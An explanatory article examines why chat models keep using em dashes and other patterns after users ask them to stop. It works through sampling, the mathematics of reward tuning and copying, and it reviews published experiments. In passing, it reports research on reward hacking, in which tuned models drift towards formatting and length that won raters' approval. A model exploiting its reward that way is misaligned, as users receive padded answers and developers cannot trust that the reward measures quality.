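# Why language models keep repeating patterns after being told to stop

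## The problem and how chat models are made

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are neural networks that write text one small piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. They follow most written instructions, but they often fail when asked to stop doing something. A user may ask a model to stop using a punctuation mark, phrase, format or rule, and it comes back a few answers later, or even in the same answer as a promise to leave it out.

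The best-known case is the em dash (—), the long dash that sets off a phrase inside a sentence. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, one user posted ChatGPT's response to what the user called the 1000th request to drop the mark. ChatGPT apologised and promised to "keep pushing back against the reflex", but used a pair of em dashes to set off a list in the same reply. Another user wrote that a reminder works for about two drafts. In a separate thread, *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user complained that ChatGPT confirmed several times that it had understood and saved the preference, then kept using em dashes in the same conversation. Engadget reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since announced that ChatGPT will obey the request if the user puts it in the custom instructions, a settings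 field for standing preferences.

ChatGPT's apology also included the explanation that the style guides behind its training were full of em dashes. This explanation deserves little weight, because a model has no record of its training to look up. It generates a plausible account, just as it generates plausible text about everything else.

### Three kinds of persistence

Complaints of this sort cover at least three different failures.

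A *default habit* is a pattern that a model often produces without being asked. One example is using em dashes in the first answer of a new conversation when the user's message has none. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, points out that a person usually needs a shortcut or a menu to type an em dash, whereas a model can output one as easily as a comma.

A *copied pattern* is one that a model continues because it appears earlier in the text. Suppose an assistant has ended five answers with a bulleted summary, and the user then asks for plain paragraphs. The sixth answer also ends with a bulleted summary, although the same model might never write one in a fresh conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives a simpler example from a model without any training as an assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?",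 the model may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

*Relapse* means continuing to carry out an instruction that the user has withdrawn. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, describes a coding assistant whose user wants an extra helper function, `audit_log`, in every solution. The assistant complies for a few tasks, and then the user drops the requirement. Several turns later, the assistant still includes the function, occasionally next to a comment saying it has been removed. Hardly any program would otherwise contain `audit_log`, so a default habit cannot be the cause. Zhu counts a relapse only when the code itself contains the function, not when the assistant merely mentions the old rule.

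Zhu contrasts relapse with a better-studied failure, in which a model follows instructions less reliably as a conversation grows, even though they still apply. Simple forgetting explains this fading better than it explains relapse, because a model that lost track of older text would lose the old rule before the newer message withdrawing it.

Real complaints often mix these failures. By the third draft of an essay, the first two drafts have filled the conversation with em dashes, which the model can copy in addition to its default tendency to use them. Telling the two causes apart requires running the same request in an empty conversation.

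### Tokens, sampling and odds

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, the word "time" is one token and the same word with a space in front is another. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of what happens when a prompt bans a word, therefore had to add up the probabilities of each banned word in several capitalisations, each with and without a leading space.

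The network computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Two settings usually affect sampling. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be drawn, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. Rana used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities as they are, and a top-p of 0.9, which keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce one reply that follows a ban and another that breaks it, so Rana took 16 samples for each prompt.

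Small probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose an essay has 300 places where an em dash would fit, and an instruction has lowered its probability to 1% at each. If the places are independent, the chance of an essay with no em dash is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At 0.1% per place, the chance rises to about 74%, so about one essay in four still has a dash. Reliably avoiding em dashes therefore requires a very low probability at every place.

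Much of the research measures changes in *odds* rather than in probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p), and the *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 and log-odds of about 2.2. Log-odds suit language models because lowering a token's logit by a fixed amount lowers its log-odds by the same amount.

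Imagine an instruction that divides the odds of a pattern by 20, which subtracts about 3 from its log-odds. A pattern that starts at a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. The instruction cuts them to 0.0125, and the probability falls to about 1%. A pattern that starts at 0.9 has its odds cut from 9 to 0.45, but its probability is still 31%. The instruction reduces the odds by the same factor in both cases, but in the second it would seem to the user to have hardly worked. Real instructions do not shift every pattern equally, but the example shows why the *baseline probability*, the probability of a pattern when no prohibition is given, matters so much in what follows.

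### How an instruction reaches the model

The network receives a conversation as one flat sequence of tokens, although the user sees separate speakers. Lambert describes the *chat template*, the software that produces this sequence. It writes each message as an opening marker, the speaker's role, the text and a closing marker. The sequence often begins with a *system prompt*, text from the developer that the user normally does not see. Lambert's example tells the model to answer in the style of a pirate. At the end, the template starts an empty message in the assistant's name, and the model continues from there.

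A request to avoid em dashes is thus more text in the sequence, and it works by changing the probabilities of the tokens that come after it. Training can teach a network to give great weight to a user's commands, but this learned tendency competes with others. Rana opens with a question about the capital of France that forbids the word "Paris". The ban lowers the probability of "Paris", while the rest of the question raises it. A message withdrawing an instruction works the same way. Unless the software edits the conversation, the old instruction stays in the sequence, followed by the message that cancels it.

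OpenAI's programming interface gives developers a more direct way to discourage or encourage a token. The *logit bias* setting adds a number between −100 and 100 to the score of a chosen token. An older version of OpenAI's help page describes −100 as a ban, but the current version says the effect depends on the model and the prompt. The setting applies to tokens rather than words, so a developer who wants to remove "time" has to list both token versions of it.

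### Attention and feed-forward layers

Nearly all current chat models use the transformer, a network design that keeps a list of numbers for each token position and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The model in Rana's study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has 28 layers. Each layer has two main parts. *Attention* lets a position draw information from earlier positions, and learned weights determine how much it takes from each. Without attention, the words "do not" at the start of a prompt could not affect a word chosen later. The *feed-forward network* then processes each position by itself, and many learned associations, such as the one between France and Paris, appear to be stored there.

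Both parts add their output to the running list of numbers, and a final step converts the list at the last position into one score per token. Because the contributions add up, researchers can estimate how much each part raised or lowered the score of a forbidden word. They can also identify individual attention components with a recognisable function, such as induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier.

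### The stages of training

Training starts with a *base model*, a network that learns only to predict text. At each token of a huge collection of documents, the training procedure penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. This objective does not refer to a user or to obedience. Lambert illustrates the result with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with fragments of web text about senators and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a model further trained as an assistant, names Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

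That further training is called *post-training*, and it usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The network is still trained to predict the next token, now on example conversations, and the penalty normally applies only to the assistant's side. It learns to imitate the answers token by token, presumably including their punctuation. Other models wrote many of those answers. Lambert notes that the roughly one million examples behind Tülu 3 came largely from systems such as GPT-4o, so one model's habits can end up in the next model's training data.

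The next stages train the model on comparisons instead of examples to imitate. People, or other models, look at two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A *reward model* learns from these choices to give any answer a single score. The usual method, called the Bradley-Terry model, treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that a judge prefers the first to the second. If the first answer scores 1 point higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. If judges chose answers with em dashes slightly more often, for whatever reason, the reward model could learn to give those answers higher scores.

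Developers then tune the chat model towards high scores while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the exact solution to this problem, and for two answers A and B it comes down to one line:

log-odds of A over B after tuning = log-odds of A over B before tuning + (score of A − score of B) / β

Suppose two answers differ only in that A has em dashes and B has none, and the starting model is twice as likely to write B. If A scores 0.2 higher than B and β is 0.1, the second term is 2, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7.4. After tuning, A is about 3.7 times as likely as B. If the two answers score the same, tuning doesn't change the odds, and the model keeps whatever habit it had before. Actual training only approximates this solution.

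*Preference optimization* has the same goal but doesn't use a separate reward model. Its most common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on the pairs, widening the gap between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers relative to the starting model. Lambert notes that, as a side effect, the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. Some researchers suspect that the lost probability shifts to behaviour that appears in neither answer.

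In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes new answers during training, a scorer grades them, and the procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grade usually applies to the whole answer, so rewarding a correct and friendly reply full of em dashes can reinforce the dashes too. When the scorer is a reward model, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that a single number cannot capture everything people want from an answer, and that optimization then drifts towards surface features that reliably won approval, such as formatting or an authoritative tone. In a newer variant, the scorer is a program that, for example, runs tests on code or compares a mathematical result with the known one. Those checks don't depend on punctuation, though a developer could write one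 that counts em dashes.

Companies rarely publish every step, and leading models go through many rounds of these stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest open example, a family of models. The base model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then from another 100 billion selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding. The main assistant versions then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in that order. The team released checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from every stage, so anyone can look for the stage at which a habit appears. Such comparisons are complicated because the team deliberately included instruction data in the 100 billion tokens, so even the base model had seen some text of the kind that assistants write.

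### The central question

A pattern may survive a request to stop because of how the model predicts text, the rewards used in tuning, or both. Prediction could be the cause if the pattern was common in the training text or is already in the conversation, and the instruction is too weak to override it. Rewards could be the cause if judges favoured the pattern, or if tuning seldom rewarded the model for obeying a ban. Freeburg (2026) argues in *The Last Fingerprint* that the training text made the em dash habit available, and that tuning then amplified it in some models and removed it in others. Copied patterns and relapses may have different causes. If rewards are the cause, changing them should fix the failure, but a cause in prediction itself could affect any model that writes by continuing a text.

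## The competing explanations and what each predicts

On the *prediction account*, a prohibition fails because the training text and the conversation make the pattern too probable for the prohibition to outweigh. On the *reward account*, it fails because of what tuning rewarded. The two accounts often predict the same behaviour.

### The prediction account

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the argument, although its subject is accuracy rather than prohibitions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well the output fits the input. The second is how common the output is in general, so common outputs have an advantage among those that fit.

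Some tasks have only one right output. The cipher rot-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so a coded message has exactly one decoding. A perfect predictor would give that decoding all the probability, however common or rare it was. A real network only estimates these probabilities, so it leaves some probability on wrong decodings, and more on the common ones. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simple cipher, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

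They argue only that unlikely outputs are harder for a language model, not that they are impossible. They also leave post-training out of the analysis, reasoning that the prediction stage is much longer. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) later found that OpenAI's o1, which had a different kind of tuning, did better than its predecessors but still performed worse on unlikely examples. Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 or o1, so these results are better evidence that the effect exists than of its present size.

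Bayes' rule also applies to a prohibition, and it is simplest in log-odds:

log-odds of the pattern after the prohibition = log-odds before + log [P(prohibition | text with the pattern) / P(prohibition | text without it)]

The last term is negative if requests to avoid the pattern usually come before text that avoids it. Its size depends on how reliably people in the training text obeyed such requests, and on how well the network learned this. If the training text contains few such requests, the network may underestimate the term's size, in which case it will keep producing a common pattern.

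Earlier examples in the conversation push the other way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured this push in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the conversation with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as an unusual personality would, for example a psychopathic one, and recorded the probability that the next answer would match. They also changed the network's internal activations directly, a method called *steering*. The two effects added up in log-odds:

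log-odds of a matching answer = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less. The last term is the steering strength, m, times its effect per unit, a. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with measurements not used to fit it.

A prohibition could enter this sum as one more negative term. With b = −3, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the log-odds of another em dash after 36 of them are −3 + 6 = 3, a probability of 95%. A prohibition that subtracts 3 lowers this only to 50%, but at the start of the conversation it would have cut the probability from about 5% to 0.25%. These numbers are invented, and Bigelow and colleagues tested personalities, not prohibitions. A fixed subtraction is also a simplification, because Rana found that although violations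 become more common as the baseline probability rises, the effect of a ban varies widely between prompts with the same baseline.

### The reward account

Wang and colleagues describe length as the most common example of a surface feature that tuning rewards by accident. Raters find complex answers hard to judge and often take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns the association, and the chat model then pads its answers with repeated statements and empty phrases. Freeburg suggests that tuning rewards em dashes in a similar way, because raters take prose full of them to be precise and articulate. Freeburg has no ratings to support this, so it remains a conjecture.

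The mathematics of tuning shows how far a small preference can go. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start with training that only maximises the score. The best possible model would then always write the single highest-scoring text, even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty for drifting from the starting point, or *reference model*, prevents this. It equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / old probability). For a given prompt, the best possible model is then

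π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The symbols mean the following:

- y is a complete answer.
- π₀(y) is the probability that the reference model writes y. The reference is usually the model after SFT.
- r(y) is the score, or reward, of y.
- β is the price of leaving the reference model. A low β lets small differences in score cause large changes.
- exp(r(y)/β) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r(y)/β.
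- Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.
- π*(y) is the probability of y after ideal training.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so log π*(y) must equal log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Comparing two answers cancels the constant and leaves the log-odds rule that Lambert gives. Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out.

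Suppose the reference model uses a pattern in 5% of its answers, and answers with the pattern score 0.3 higher than answers without it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would prefer the answer with the pattern only 57% of the time. But with β = 0.1, the log-odds of the pattern rise by 0.3/0.1 = 3, which multiplies its odds by exp(3), or about 20, from 0.053 to 1.06. The pattern now appears in about 51% of answers.

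A user then adds a prohibition that lowers the log-odds by 3. In the tuned model, the probability of the pattern falls from 51% to about 5%, or one answer in 20, which is the untuned model's rate without a prohibition. The same prohibition lowers the untuned model's probability to about 0.26%, or about one answer in 380. The prohibition lowers the log-odds equally in both models, but the tuned model starts from a higher probability because of the reward.

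This assumes that the pattern keeps its advantage of 0.3 when the prompt forbids it. A developer could prevent that by including prohibitions in the training prompts and penalizing violations. If each violation lowered the score by 0.5 points and the pattern had no offsetting advantage on those prompts, the 0.26% would fall to about 0.002%. Training that rarely includes such prompts reinforces the pattern but doesn't teach the model to avoid it when told to.

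Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a low β, a network that can't match the ideal distribution drifts towards a few high-scoring outputs. A favoured habit could then become even more common than the formula implies.

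### Why a stubborn habit does not reveal its source

A user of the tuned model in the example cannot tell that a reward is responsible for the pattern, because the same prohibition would also have lowered the pattern's probability to 5% if training text alone had set it at 51%.

Some reward could account for any habit a tuned model has. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, defines an implicit reward for any tuned model as β × log(tuned probability / reference probability). Putting this reward into the formula for the best model gives back the tuned model exactly. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) adds that multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the best model unchanged. For example, an advantage of 0.3 with β at 0.1 has the same effect as an advantage of 3 with β at 1.

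Finding the source requires the reference model, the training data or both. For example, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's recurring story elements, the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The reference model alone would not always identify the source, because it has usually been through SFT and may have picked up the habit there. Prediction can also shape the reward, since raters tend to favour text to which a base model already assigns high probability, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes.

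### The effect of length

Under either account, small chances of a violation add up over a long answer. With a 1% chance at each of 50 independent opportunities, about 39% of texts contain at least one violation. To get this below 5%, the chance per opportunity must fall to about 0.1%, which means lowering the log-odds by a further 2.3. If the 5% and 0.26% in the reward example were chances per opportunity, the tuned model would break the prohibition in 92% of such texts and the untuned model in 12%.

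A model's opportunities to use an em dash may not be independent, because a model that has used one may copy it. Copying increases the number of dashes in a text but not the share of texts with at least one, because it can only start after the first dash. Researchers who record both figures can see whether one violation makes later ones more likely.

Accumulation may not fully explain Freeburg's measurements. Under an explicit ban, GPT-4.1 used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words in essays of about 1,000 words, and 6.97 when the prompt asked for 5,000 words. Accumulation alone would leave the rate per 1,000 words unchanged. Freeburg attributes the rise to the larger number of transitions in a long text, but copying would also produce it. The longer test covered only three topics instead of ten, so the choice of topics may explain part of the difference.

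### Three meanings of "fundamental constraint"

Someone who calls the failure a fundamental constraint may mean that no setting of the network's weights would make it comply. This is true in a narrow sense, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities never produces an exact zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum of penalised reward training also gives every output some probability if the reference model does. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that does reach zero, by removing every text with a banned word and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. A network may be unable to match that target exactly, but software can achieve it by discarding bad answers and sampling again.

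However, users only need the probability of a banned pattern to be very low, and some models achieve this. In Freeburg's test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used no em dashes under an explicit ban. A few essays can't show how low the probability is, but they do show that chat models can comply with this ban. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves that, within its framework, for any behaviour that tuning makes rarer but doesn't remove, some prompt can bring it back. That theorem is about hostile prompts, not requests to stop the behaviour.

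A perfect predictor of human text would break a prohibition as often as the people in its training text did under similar requests, so if those people usually complied, the model would too. This counts against the claim that any predictor of human text will keep repeating prohibited patterns, however good it becomes. The argument by McCoy and colleagues doesn't support that claim either, because in their cipher example the advantage of common outputs comes from estimation errors, which a perfect predictor wouldn't make. The claim could still hold if human text contains too few prohibitions followed by long, careful compliance, but then the cause would be the data.

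Next-token training can also teach a network to stop copying. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a tendency to copy appears early in training and at first harms the model's predictions, and a mechanism that suppresses it develops later. One task states the capitals of two countries and then returns to the first country, so copying the latest capital gives the wrong answer. Next-token training therefore does not reward copying everywhere, though a network that learns to suppress copying in such cases may still fail to do so when a user asks for it.

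The last meaning is that a model can comply only by giving up something else. The reward formula measures one such loss with its KL penalty. If a model drops every answer with the pattern and scales up the probabilities of the rest proportionally, the KL divergence equals −log of the share of answers that had no pattern to begin with. With β = 0.1, the penalty for removing a pattern is 0.005 points of score if 5% of answers originally had it, 0.07 points if 51% did, and 0.46 points if 99% did. Training favors removing the pattern only if doing so raises the score by more than the penalty.

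The number of points a model loses by avoiding a pattern doesn't show whether its answer is worse for the reader. A writer can replace most em dashes with commas or full stops with little harm to the text, but forbidding the word "Paris" in a question about the capital of France forces a worse answer. A prohibition may also make the model less likely to use the pattern when a user wants it. Researchers can test for both problems by comparing the quality of answers with and without the prohibition, and by checking whether the model still uses the pattern on request.

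### Predictions

The accounts differ most clearly on four points.

| | Prediction account | Reward account |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | The pattern is already common, or the model readily copies it | The pattern is rarer or easier to suppress, and becomes stubborn during post-training |
| Larger models | Failure rates change with size even under the same post-training | Models of the same size differ if their rewards differ |
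| New patterns | There is no default habit, but the model copies the pattern once it fills the conversation | There is no special resistance, unless tuning rewarded consistency in general |
| Retraining | Patterns outside the new training remain hard to suppress if they are likely | Changing the reward removes the failure, including for other patterns if the training covers enough of them |

Base models are hard to test because many of them don't treat requests as instructions. A researcher can show the model several documents in which a request to avoid a pattern is followed by text that avoids it, then measure whether the model's continuation avoids it too. It is simpler to compare how often base and instruct models use a pattern when nothing prohibits it. Freeburg found four em dashes in 8,186 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in 9,241 words from its instruct version.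 This fits the view that post-training can remove a tendency, but if both versions used dashes at the same rate and each dash occurred independently, all four would still fall in the base model's text about 5% of the time.

Freeburg's combination of the two accounts is plausible, but Freeburg acknowledges that it is hard to refute because both high and low rates of em dashes fit it. Freeburg proposes testing a family of models trained on text with little Markdown, the simple markup used for many headings and bulleted lists online. If em dashes come from Markdown, the base versions of these models should rarely use them.

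The prediction account is compatible with larger models doing either better or worse, because a larger network learns common phrases more firmly but also learns more about what a request implies. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) collected tasks on which larger models did worse, including one that asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". Its explanation for several such tasks is that small models can neither complete the pattern nor follow the instruction, medium-sized ones can only complete the pattern, and still larger ones might do both. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance recovered in this way on a pattern-breaking task when one worked example was added to the prompt. On the reward account, size matters mainly because a stronger model can exploit a flawed score more fully, and Wang and colleagues expect this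 to make such problems worse.

New patterns allow a cleaner test. A researcher can invent a mark or word that no rater has seen, so rewards can't easily have created a habit of using it. An advantage that multiplies the odds by 20 raises a chance of one in a million to about 20 in a million, and an output with no chance under the reference model stays at zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about very low values of β, where training concentrates on the best answers the reference model could already write. If the model keeps using the invented mark after ten examples and a request to stop, copying is the likelier cause. Rewards could still contribute indirectly if raters liked answers that matched the style of earlier ones. The same applies to Zhu's `audit_log` function. Raters had no reason to favour the function itself, but tuning may have taught the model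 to treat it as a standing instruction and keep including it.

If retraining removed the habit, that would not show that rewards had caused it, because rewards can remove a habit they did not create. For example, if training text alone gave a pattern a 51% chance, a reward disadvantage of 0.3 with β at 0.1 would lower it to 5%. Retraining also need not use rewards. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT could bring the variety of a model's outputs closer to a target whether the model started with too little variety or too much. A more informative experiment would train a model to obey prohibitions on some patterns, then test whether it obeys prohibitions on others with the same baseline probability. If obedience carried over at every baseline, a lack of suitable training would be the better explanation. If it carried over only to patterns that were unlikely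 anyway, that would support the prediction account.

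## What deployed chat models do when told to stop

### Forum reports and OpenAI's fix

Users on OpenAI's forum report that ChatGPT can keep using em dashes despite reminders, saved preferences and direct edits. In *Cannot get responses to not include dashes and em dashes*, one user had added the request to ChatGPT's memory and settings, but when reminded, ChatGPT would agree and immediately use the mark again. Another user gave more than 20 reminders in one session. In *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes*, a user said they had selected a sentence with an em dash and asked ChatGPT to remove or replace the dash, but the new version still contained one.

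Copying could contribute to some of these failures, since the sentence the user wanted corrected already contained an em dash. Users rarely mention when the first em dash appeared, so their posts aren't enough to distinguish copying from a default habit.

A few users reported success. One said that putting "Avoid: em dashes" towards the end of the system prompt worked in OpenAI's API, but that ChatGPT remained a problem. In *Please make it stop using em dashes!*, another user posted a small test. GPT-4o, with no special prompt, used 5 em dashes on the first try and 8 on the second. A ChatGPT persona called Monday used none on either try after a prompt that cast it as a student who would fail for using one. The user changed both the persona and the prompt, so it is unclear which made the difference.

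In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed complaints of this kind about models from eight developers. They note that nobody knows how many conversations the posts are drawn from, so the posts can't show how common a failure is. People who reply in the same thread have also read each other's complaints, so their reports aren't independent. Many posts don't identify the exact model, and a company can change the model without changing its name, as Xiaomi did on 25 September 2026. The forum threads are good evidence that the failure happens, even straight after ChatGPT has acknowledged the request, but they can't show how often it happens or why.

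Altman announced in November 2025 that ChatGPT would follow custom instructions not to use em dashes, which it had previously ignored (Engadget, *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*). He called the change a "small but happy win" (Storyboard18, *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users*, 2025), and OpenAI confirmed it on Threads (Gizmodo, *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*). The announcement did not cover requests typed during a conversation. Altman gave no failure rate and did not explain how OpenAI had made the change. Brewster (2026) describes it as tuning in GPT-5.1, but a company could also reword its hidden system prompt or replace the dashes after the model has written them.

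### Freeburg's experiment

Freeburg ran the most direct published test in February and March 2026, on twelve models from five providers. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, in a new conversation and without a system prompt. One version of the prompt said only "Write a 1000-word essay about" the topic. The other also asked for "flowing prose paragraphs only" and ruled out "any markdown formatting", including headers, bullet points, bold text and lists. Each model wrote about 10,000 words per version, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three topics because of usage limits. Freeburg then counted the em dashes, headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists in the essays.

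The results, per 1,000 words, were as follows.

| Model | Em dashes, plain request | Em dashes, no markdown | Markdown features, plain request | Markdown features, no markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.29 | 1.31 | 6.15 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.51 | 0.18 | 5.36 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 | 0.0 |
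| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Every model obeyed the instruction about markdown almost completely. The instruction did not mention em dashes, and its effect on them ranged from none in GPT-4o Mini to a 98% drop in Claude Opus 4.6 and a 100% drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's two Llama models never used em dashes, and Freeburg checked that they were not substituting double hyphens or shorter dashes.

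Whether the other models overuse em dashes depends on which human writing they are compared with. Freeburg counted em dashes in eight published human essays, 57,232 words in all, and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words. The essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so one human author used em dashes more often than any model in the table. Brewster analysed 1,276 essays from the newsletter platform Substack and found about one per 1,000 words in top essays from before ChatGPT. GPT-4.1 used em dashes at about three times the human rate by Freeburg's count and about ten times by Brewster's.

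Freeburg also gave an explicit prohibition to only four of the twelve models. It repeated the markdown instruction and added "Do not use em dashes." Freeburg did new runs of all three versions for these models, again counting em dashes per 1,000 words.

| Model | Plain request | No markdown | No markdown and no em dashes | Share of em dashes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 | 34% |
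| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0% |

When told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 used them at rates 66% and 82% lower, respectively, than under the plain request. A user who wanted none would hardly have noticed the drop, because GPT-4.1 still averaged almost four per essay. If each dash occurred independently, about one GPT-4.1 essay in 50 and one DeepSeek essay in five would have had none. McGill University's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* summarises Freeburg's result as almost total resistance to instructions. That is how the failure looks to a reader, but it overstates the finding even for GPT-4.1.

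The contrast was sharper in Freeburg's 5,000-word essays. GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words under the plain request and about half as many under the prohibition. Claude Opus 4.6 used 12.91 under the plain request and none under the other versions.

Comparing the plain-request results in the two tables shows roughly how much the counts vary by chance. GPT-5.4's rate was 1.43 in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second, or roughly 14 and 8 dashes if each set came to 10,000 words. GPT-4.1's rates, 10.62 and 11.51, were proportionally much closer. The large differences between models are therefore probably real, but ten essay topics can't show how the same models would write emails or reports.

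The experiment also differs from what the forum users described. Freeburg used the providers' programming interfaces, where no hidden ChatGPT prompt or saved memory could affect the results, and gave each instruction once, before the model had written anything. The essays therefore show a default habit, plus any copying that began within the same essay, but not what happens when a user asks the model to stop after three drafts full of em dashes.

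### Markdown, old books or raters' taste

Freeburg attributes em dashes to "markdown leaking into prose". Much of the text that models learn from comes from sites that use markdown, such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, where hyphens mark list items and rows of hyphens divide sections. The em dash has no function in markdown, but Freeburg argues that models learn to treat all dashes as boundaries between ideas, and that the em dash is the only one that also belongs in ordinary prose. An instruction to avoid markdown therefore removes the headings and bullets but leaves the em dash. Tuning makes the habit stronger or weaker.

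The survival of em dashes in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 is only weak evidence for this account, because the instruction never mentioned em dashes and almost any other account would fit the result too. The fall in the Claude models is harder to explain. If the em dash counts as ordinary punctuation, an instruction about headings and lists should not have removed 98% of them from Claude Opus 4.6. Perhaps that model associates em dashes with formatting, which would support a link to markdown, or perhaps the request for "flowing prose" was enough to discourage them. Freeburg always gave the two parts of the instruction together. Testing each part separately would show which one mattered.

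Models that use more markdown tend to use more em dashes. Across the twelve models, the two plain-request rates have a correlation of about 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. However, several of the models come from the same company, and raters who liked tidy, emphatic answers could have encouraged both habits. There are also large exceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 used very little markdown but more than twice as many em dashes as GPT-4o Mini, which used a lot of markdown.

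Freeburg's comparison of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B counts against the markdown account more than for it. The base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the tuned model used none, which Freeburg takes as proof that the tendency exists before tuning. But the base model also produced 28 markdown features (about 3.4 per 1,000 words). If learning markdown made a model use em dashes, this one should have used many, yet its rate was below Brewster's figure for human essays. The tuned model produced only 5 markdown features in a slightly longer sample, so tuning reduced both markdown and em dashes. Meta's training text may differ from other companies', and nobody can check whether tuning raised the em dash rate in the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested unless those companies supply the base versions. The check is already possible for DeepSeek V3, which uses em dashes often,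 because DeepSeek released both the base and tuned versions. Freeburg wrongly lists DeepSeek among the companies whose base weights are not public.

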